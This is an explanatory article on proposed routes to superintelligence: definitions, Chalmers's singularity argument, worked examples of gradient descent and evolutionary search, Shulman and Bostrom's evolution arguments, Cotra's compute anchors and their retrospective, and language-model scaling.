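# Machine learning, neural networks and evolutionary search as routes to superintelligence

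## What superintelligence means and how machines learn

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that would far exceed human performance in almost every kind of mental work. Researchers have proposed very different routes to it, including repeating biological evolution inside a computer, training larger and larger neural networks, letting programs learn by trial and error, handing AI research over to AI systems, and copying the human brain. Most of these routes rest on a few learning methods that a reader can work through with pencil and paper.

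The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A program that plays Go better than any human is not superintelligent by this definition, because Go is only one domain. The definition doesn't specify how much "greatly" is or which humans to compare with. Bostrom's 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, made the comparison with the best human brains.

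Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give more specific definitions in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at or above the level of the median human on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Because current models already beat people at many things, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects. Artificial superintelligence, ASI, has to beat large organizations of experts. As a minimum, it must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited tools they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. A system that matched human experts in every field without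 surpassing them would fall between the two thresholds.

Behind these informal bars stands a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward that agent π can expect in task μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. Simpler tasks therefore count more, and a program ten bits longer divides a task's weight by 1,024. Nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure can find K for every task, but it helps make sense of a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two rough regions. Below, AGI means a system at about human level across a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and ASI has Bostrom's looser meaning unless a source sets a different threshold.

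### Ways of being smarter than a human

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The forms suit different jobs. If the job is to find one fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one would. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually build the others, so all three would have the same reach in the long run.

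Companies and universities are already collectives of minds, so a definition of collective superintelligence must set a high bar. *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's criterion that the system must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It is not obvious that adding minds would be enough to meet it. One commenter on the reading-group guide counted significant advances on four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organized, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. His informal count cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters for machines because a collective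 of AI systems might absorb research that human scientists cannot, but it would face the same hard problems.

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list of the advantages digital minds have over biological ones. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at roughly 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 meters per second or less, while optical links carry signals at the speed of light. These figures compare individual parts, though, and the brain makes up for slow parts by running a huge number of them at once. Bostrom granted that its total computing power still compared well with that of computers in 2014.

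Copying and shared memory look like the stronger advantages. A human expert takes decades to train and her children inherit none of that training, whereas a trained program can be copied like any other file. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronize every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them has learned. They would need to store knowledge in a common format, which the first emulated brains would not do. Genewein and colleagues note that identical neural networks can also pool the adjustments that training makes to them. Sotala writes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a digital mind could also redesign its own algorithms and add mental modules.

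Genewein and colleagues take a counterargument from Neil Lawrence. Humans can take in and put out far less information per second than they process internally, which may force them to form compact abstractions. A machine with enormous bandwidth has less need of abstractions and might never form good ones. Training on human text seems to supply some of the abstractions humans have already formed, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

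### Chalmers's argument

None of this shows that anyone will reach superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out step by step the argument that someone will, so that opponents can see what they have to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument rests on three premises, each of which assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision intervenes.

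The equivalence premise holds that there will be AI. Chalmers supports it by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The extension premise is that AI will soon lead to AI+. Whether this is true depends on how the AI is created. Human reproduction routinely creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction does not produce geniuses. The premise requires an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

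The amplification premise is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, because a system better than humans at designing machines can design a better designer than humans can, and that designer can design a still better one, and so on.

The technical routes are meant to support different premises. Copying the brain is meant to support equivalence, but Chalmers doubts that it supports extension, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no smarter. Machine learning and artificial evolution are meant to support both, because anyone who reaches human level this way can improve the algorithm and run it for longer. Proposals for new architectures mostly concern equivalence, because their proponents think today's networks will not reach human level. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is a plan for putting the amplification premise into practice.

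Chalmers also thinks amplification is the most promising point to attack. It assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above where it started. We cannot tell by reasoning alone which series describes the real world. Chalmers replies that the thesis need not hold for all systems or forever, just for one kind of system over enough generations. It also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability would be enough, if better programmers can build better programmers and other useful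 abilities rise along with it.

Prinz (2013) objects that the argument would also imply that the singularity (the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Chalmers argues for) already exists. Chalmers was cautious about dates. In 2010 he thought that software was the bottleneck, that nobody had come close to the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

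### One weight and three points

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Training means finding good weights. The smallest possible network, y = wx, has one weight and no extra function. For the data points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the right weight is w = 2. Because the answer is known, it is easy to follow how different methods search for it.

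All of them need a measure of error. A common choice is to square each miss and add the squares, which for these points gives E = 14(w − 2)². With w = 0, the program predicts zero for every point, misses by 2, 4 and 6, and has an error of 4 + 16 + 36 = 56.

**Gradient descent** uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering w reduces the error. The slope of the error is 28(w − 2), or −56 at the start, so the error falls as w rises. The method then multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.025, and subtracts the result from w. The first step takes w from 0 to 0.025 × 56 = 1.4.

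| Step | w | Slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | −56 | 56 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −16.8 | 5.04 |
| 2 | 1.82 | −5.04 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.946 | −1.51 | 0.04 |

Each step closes 70% of the remaining distance, and the steps shrink automatically as the slope flattens. If the learning rate is above 1/14, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the original distance to it, so w gets farther away with every step.

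**Mutation and selection** do not use the slope. The search starts again at w = 0. Each step adds a random number between −1 and 1 to the weight and keeps the new weight only if its error is lower. Suppose the random draws are as follows.

| Trial | Mutation | New w | Error | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 80.64 | no |
| 2 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 16.94 | yes |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 40.46 | no |
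| 4 | +0.5 | 1.4 | 5.04 | yes |
| 5 | +0.8 | 2.2 | 0.56 | yes |
| 6 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 3.50 | no |
| 7 | +0.3 | 2.5 | 3.50 | no |
| 8 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 0.14 | yes |

This works too, but half the trials were wasted. The cost is easy to count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Scoring one weight takes 11 FLOP and a full gradient step takes 14, so the three gradient steps cost 42 FLOP and the eight trials 107, for a worse result. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed, operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a day completes 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)

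Gradient descent has a small advantage over random mutation when a network has one weight, and an enormous one when it has a million. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network to find the slope for every weight at once, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. A random mutation of a million weights points almost at right angles to the downhill direction. Typically only about a thousandth of its length lies along that line, and half the time that part points uphill. This is why practically every large neural network today learns by gradient descent. That includes large language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Formulas called scaling laws relate these models' error to their size and to the amount of data and compute used to train them.

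But gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Suppose the squared error is replaced with a cruder score, the number of the three points that the program predicts to within 1. At w = 0 the score is zero, and it stays zero if w moves a little either way. The slope is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves w unchanged. Mutation and selection can still change w, provided that the rule also accepts ties. With the same eight draws, w drifts through −0.4, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 without getting any points right, reaches 1.2 and gets one right, and ends at 1.5 with two right. Evolution needs only a score, but it has no reason to favor improvements that the score doesn't reward. Every weight between 1⅔ and 2⅓ gets all three points right, so within that range nothing pushes w closer to 2.

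Many scores, such as whether a program compiles, provide no gradient to follow. *What's Evolutionary Programming (EP)?*, an introductory text, recommends evolutionary search where gradient descent is impossible, and also for rugged problems with many locally optimal solutions, where a purely downhill method can get stuck at the nearest one. Evolutionary search takes a lot of computation. For this reason, Bostrom classed genetic algorithms as "brute force" in Live Science's *5 Ways the Superintelligence Revolution Might Happen*, since massive hardware could, up to a point, substitute for mathematical insight. He disliked the prospect because the approach might succeed without anyone understanding the result.

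**Reinforcement learning** is somewhere between the two. The program takes actions and receives a number called a reward, but never sees the correct answer. In the small example, suppose the reward is the negative of the squared error and the program, now at w = 1.4, tries 1.3 and 1.5. The rewards are −6.86 and −3.50. They differ by 3.36 over a distance of 0.2, so the program can calculate a slope of 16.8 from the rewards alone. Calculus gave the same figure for w = 1.4, but with the opposite sign, because the aim there was to lower the error and here it is to raise the reward.

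Real systems do this statistically. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, the system tries some of them, and gradient descent changes the weights so that actions that earned more reward become more probable. The gradient is computed through the network but need not be computed through the game, laboratory or test suite that produces the reward. Delayed rewards make this hard. A chess program makes dozens of moves before the game is won or lost, and the training algorithm has to work out which moves contributed to the result.

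### Evolutionary programming and evolutionary algorithms

The idea of reaching machine intelligence by mutation and selection is as old as much of the field. Lawrence Fogel, an engineer who worked at General Dynamics in San Diego, began to develop what he called evolutionary programming in 1960, according to *Lawrence J. Fogel*, an entry in the engineering-history wiki ETHW. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) mutated finite-state machines rather than neural networks. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of internal states, and it reads a symbol, outputs another and switches state according to a table. Fogel and his colleagues ran parent and offspring on the same recorded history, scored both against a goal, and made the better one the next parent.

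In one series of experiments, the starting machine had five states and the task was to predict the next symbol in a repeating string of ones and zeros. Fogel regarded prediction as a keystone of intelligent behavior, a view that the builders of language models would recognize. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel recall in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* that evolutionary programming began as an alternative way of generating artificial intelligence.

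The meaning of "evolutionary programming" later changed. *Evolutionary Programming* (Eiben and Smith, 2011) describes a contemporary version that mostly optimizes numerical values and has absorbed much from a related method called evolution strategies. It allows almost any representation and any kind of mutation, so it is hard to say what the standard form is. Unlike genetic algorithms, which combine parts of two parents, evolutionary programming uses only mutation.

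Fogel's method is one kind of evolutionary algorithm. From here on, "evolutionary" means any search that makes varied copies of candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the better ones. The candidates can be numbers, networks or computer programs, and either a random-number generator or a language model can make the changes.

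## Repeating biological evolution on a computer

Chalmers expected human-level AI partly because engineers have foresight, which evolution lacked. The argument is older than his paper and includes a fallback. If no cleverer method works, engineers could run something like evolution on a fast enough computer.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared building intelligent machines with building aircraft. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an airplane, and a few decades after the first airplanes people could fly far better than any bird. Moravec argued that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He thought AI lacked computing power. Steam-driven aircraft had failed because their engines were too weak for their weight, and computers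 were still 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. He thought the industry could close that gap in ten years.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objects that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough, because the ideas of the day might be the wrong ones. Birds prove that flight is possible, but not that a particular workshop is building a machine that can fly. This objection still applies to every argument like Moravec's.

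Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, a far weaker claim than Moravec's. Few scientists would dispute the first premise, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the second.

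### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, noticed that people had been running two different arguments together. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
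4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The engineers in this argument can use any method, but the argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. It keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the other two with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past.

Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4 but worry about premise 3, which is easy to defend with circular reasoning. Defending it requires some reason to trust the ingenuity of engineers, and that reason can't come from evolution. Anyone who trusts engineers enough doesn't need the argument from evolution, because sufficiently ingenious engineers would also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

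In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were all hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilization. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, but it only explores small changes that help right away, while people can use theory and plan several steps ahead. He therefore treats a feature's difficulty for evolution as an upper bound on its difficulty for us. This seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but his examples are all cases in which people succeeded, and no engineer has built a machine that grows from a single cell and heals its own wounds.

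### Whether Earth was lucky

Both arguments need premise 2, but there is a problem with the obvious evidence for it, that intelligence evolved on Earth. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone who asks how hard it was will be living on a planet where it evolved, because there is nobody on the other planets to ask the question. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

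Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a planet without it, so its existence on Earth is good evidence that it isn't. The existence of intelligence on Earth doesn't provide the same evidence, because we could never have found ourselves on a planet without it.

How much our existence tells us depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom introduce with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people and know the rules, and you then learn that your room number is 10 or lower. The thought experiment asks how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

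Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers in a reference class, here the people in the rooms. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely if the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for worlds with more observers. Before you look at the room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favors heads by 100 to 1, so the odds become even.

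SIA strongly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. If that hypothesis implies 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, SIA favors it by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no conceivable fossil evidence could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the biological evidence favored the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is easy. But humans appeared late in Earth's history and have seen no aliens, which limits how easy it can be. SIA therefore favors intelligence that is fairly common but slow to evolve, or that rarely spreads between the stars.

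SIA has uncomfortable consequences. It settles a question in biology with almost no biological evidence. The same reasoning also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if you initially gave that any probability above zero. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some philosophers will accept these consequences, and advise everyone else to look at the evolutionary record.

### Octopuses, crows and locks

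Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our own existence isn't evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, since every evolved civilization finds that evolution produced it. But the selection effect doesn't require an intelligent species to share its planet with other clever animals, such as octopuses. If a feature evolved more than once, or outside our own line of descent, the need for observers doesn't explain it.

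The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless have memory, visual communication and tool use. Moravec describes a film in which divers drop a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside near an octopus. The octopus probes the bowl, returns to its lair, comes out to try again, and eventually wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork and pulls. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

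So evolution got from something like a worm to learning, memory and tool use several times over. That makes it very unlikely that this stretch of the journey took astronomical luck. Shulman lists three ways to read the evidence:

- Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once an animal has a wormlike nervous system.
- There may be a hard step between crows or octopuses and humans.
- The common ancestor may have had an unusually good brain design that its descendants could keep extending, in which case the luck came earlier.

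Eyes provide a precedent for the last possibility, contrived as it sounds. They evolved separately in many lineages, but all use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Nervous systems like ours and the octopus's also share a single origin. And an octopus brain might be more like a chess program, very good at what it does but impossible to build up into a general intelligence.

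No other species has reached the human level of intelligence. Mussini (2023) observes in *Children of time* that people who estimate the number of alien civilizations often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off for this reason. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second. Humans took over the niche of dominant tool user and wiped out many competitors.

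The timing of evolution is also evidence of how many hard steps it involved. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modeled evolution as a series of hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. In Hanson's analogy, a person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you only hear about the attempts that succeed. Even a lock that takes a million years to pick on average will seem to have taken 12 to 18 minutes, because the attempts in which it took too long failed. You therefore can't infer from the times how hard each lock was, but you can estimate roughly how many hard locks there were, because the time left over at the end tends to be about as long as the time between one hard lock and the next.

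Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so intelligence arrived about 80% of the way through its habitable period. In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete all n steps while habitable, a fraction 0.8ⁿ therefore do so this early. With seven steps the fraction is 21%, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. With 20 steps it is about 1%, and with 100 it is less than one in a billion. Human evolution probably did not depend on hundreds of hard steps, but it could have depended on three or four extremely improbable ones.

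Where those steps occurred in evolution matters a great deal for AI, because engineers already have computers and do not need to reinvent multicellular life. The model also implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman adds that AI may go from the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee to the human level with little warning.

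Carter's reasoning also counts against the idea that intelligence evolves very easily. If evolution usually needed much less than four billion years to produce it, we would expect to have appeared sooner. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that premise 2 gets strong support under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. That seems about right, though the moderate support mostly concerns what happened after nervous systems appeared.

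### The cost in computing power

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on a fast enough computer, and Shulman and Bostrom worked out how fast it would have to be. They counted neurons instead of organisms because testing a candidate mind requires simulating its brain.

The estimate starts with insects, which make up much of the animal life on land by weight. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, together they have 10²⁴ neurons. The figure per insect is deliberately high, since many insects have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying by ten to include everything from copepods to mammals gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any moment. Humans add very little to this total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

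A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS to run at natural speed, so all the neurons together take 10²⁵ × 10³ = 10²⁸ FLOPS. To get through a billion years of evolution in a single year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than nature:

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOPS

The answer depends heavily on how much detail the neurons need.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run |
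|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOPS |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ FLOPS |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ FLOPS |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end doesn't seem to. The least demanding model they mention needs only 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple neuron, which would put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.

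Either way, repeating evolution was impossible on the hardware of the time. The fastest supercomputer then, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, the 21 orders of magnitude up to 10³⁷ would take about 140 years, and even reaching 10³¹ would take a century.

A computer search for intelligence would not copy evolution exactly. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly, so in many environments lower intelligence is an advantage. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving in response. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder. Present-day systems that evolve programs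 take another shortcut by having a language model propose changes instead of making them at random.

Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, all this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That would reduce the requirement from 10³⁷ FLOPS to 10³², 10²⁷ or 10¹² FLOPS. The first two were far out of reach in 2012, while the last was a ten-thousandth of the K computer's speed. An estimate this loose can't support the hardware premise. Nobody has evolved a human-level mind on a machine of 10¹² FLOPS, which is some evidence against the largest savings, at least with the methods people have tried. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work, and rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

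### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI is roughly AI with enough impact to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The evolution anchor gives the largest estimate of the six.

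The calculation starts with the first animals with neurons, which lived about 600 million years ago. She rounds this time to 10¹⁶ seconds. She bases her estimate of the computation going on at any moment on nematodes, tiny worms that number about 10²¹, and assumes that each one's nervous system does the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOPS. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so her assumption amounts to a little over one operation per synapse per second.

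10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOPS = 10²⁵ FLOPS

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOPS = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The estimate uses worms rather than humans because there were no humans for nearly all of the last 600 million years. All the humans alive today come close to the worms' total, at about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPS if each brain does 10¹⁵.

Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is a total amount of computation, while Shulman and Bostrom's 10³⁷ FLOPS is a speed. A computer running at that speed for a year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, would perform 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. The estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 in how much computation animals do at any moment and by a factor of three in the length of time.

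The largest training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴ to make up. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

- at 5 times a year, 14.3 / 0.70 ≈ 20 years
- at 10 times a year, 14.3 / 1 ≈ 14 years

Those dates assume that growth continues unchanged for the whole period. Performing 10⁴¹ FLOP in one year would require a computer running at 3 × 10³³ FLOPS. That is the combined speed of three billion billion chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each, roughly the speed of a current AI chip. The calculation is much more useful for showing how large the gap is than as a forecast.

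Cotra did not think anyone would need this much computation. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, and thought there was about a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, which is equivalent to a hundredth of a second of evolution at 10²⁵ FLOPS. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison slightly favours machine learning, because AlphaStar only had to do one thing and started with a network that people had designed. Still, a hundredth of a second of natural selection seems very unlikely to have achieved anything.

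Her estimate could be too high, because wild populations grow as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and because survival in nature involves a lot of luck, which makes it a noisy test of ability. It could also be too low, because she left out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of the simplest early animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She put the chance that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little at 10%. She thought someone could reasonably say 25%, but could not see how to defend 50%.

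### The missing environment

Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A brain needs something to react to, and evolution already had a physical world. If the simulation had to be accurate down to individual particles, no conceivable computer could run it. Using robots in the real world would avoid this problem, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the robots would have to live at normal speed, so the important parts of evolution might take millions of years.

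They reply that nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning and ignore fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. It could also take much less computation to simulate. AI programs already learn in very simple worlds, such as board games and theorem provers, and a good test of a mind might need far fewer operations than simulating a whole lifetime.

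Suppose the environment gets the same budget as Cotra's neurons, 10²⁵ FLOPS. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square meters, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per square meter, enough for a fairly detailed video game. Divided among 10²¹ worms, it is only 10,000 FLOPS each, which is not enough to give every worm its own rich world. The disagreement is over how much of the environment's detail matters to evolution, which nobody knows. The answer determines whether simulating the environment adds a negligible amount of computation or many orders of magnitude.

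Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to quantify this objection, which Nuño Sempere had raised, but made little progress. They instead took the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and converted it into computation at the efficiency of a human brain or body. This gives upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body's, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Their work is a draft, and these figures deserve caution. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOPS on 20 watts would turn a billion years of all the sunlight reaching Earth into something like 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so their much lower figures must rest on further assumptions about how little of that energy counts. An upper bound on the computation done by living things also doesn't limit the computation needed to simulate their surroundings.

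The computation required could also be higher if human-level intelligence evolved on Earth partly by luck. If only one Earth-like planet in a million produces it, an engineer who copies the whole process should expect to run it about a million times, which raises the total from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. An engineer who can skip the unlikely steps, for example by starting with a working neural network, avoids most of the extra computation.

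### How the forecast turned out

Cotra combined her six anchors with assumptions about spending, chip prices and better algorithms to reach a forecast centered on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that this date was about twenty years too late. Cotra had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. More computing power contributed a factor of 3.6, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0.

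Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of how quickly the computation needed to match an old image-recognition program fell, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. She had also said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

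The choice of anchor turned out to matter very little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and if you keep only the one based on a human-sized brain that learns tasks lasting hours or days, the forecast barely moves. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.)

The retrospective also revisits early criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, which by the retrospective's account had not happened by 2026. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the growth in chip performance, would continue. If it does, there will eventually be enough computing power for anything, including a rerun of animal evolution. The retrospective rejects this as a criticism of the whole forecast, because AI seems on course to reach human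 level before Moore's law ends. The complaint seems fair when applied to the evolution anchor alone. Progress since 2020 came from training neural networks, and no training run with a published estimate has used even a trillionth of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

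## Training larger neural networks on more data

Most of that progress came from large language models, which learn by predicting how a text continues. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 when p is 50%, 4.6 when p is 1%, and zero when p is 100%. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next token in the text serves as the label.

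The proposed route to superintelligence is to repeat this with larger and larger networks and more and more text. It depends on the claims that predicting text very well requires a grasp of what the text is about, and that larger networks trained on more text keep getting better at prediction. There is far more evidence for the second claim than for the first.

### What a good predictor has to know

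In a text that lists the moves of a chess game, a network can predict the first few moves well by remembering which openings are popular. By the thirtieth move the position is almost certainly new, and the network can't reliably tell which moves are legal, let alone good, unless it keeps track of the pieces in some form. Proponents think much human writing is like this. The early gains come from learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases, and later gains come from predicting tokens that depend on facts, arithmetic or what a character in a story wants. Language models had to build complex representations of language to predict it as well as they do, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer about people who doubt this route.

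The argument also has a mathematical version. A file can store a token with probability p in −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. The shortest description of a long table of planetary positions is probably a law of motion plus a few starting values, so a program that compresses the table well enough has in effect found the law. Genewein and colleagues connect this to Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight, as the Legg-Hutter score does with tasks. It makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable worlds. No computer can run it, but Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as an approximation to it with limited resources. An ideal agent would then need only the predictor and planning. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and point out that current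 models still struggle to keep learning after training, handle very long texts and plan robustly.

One weakness of the argument is that what people write is often false. A model that perfectly predicted the posts on a forum full of misremembered facts would reproduce the errors. It might well also encode the correct facts, since they would help it predict other texts, but the training does not reward it for answering truthfully.

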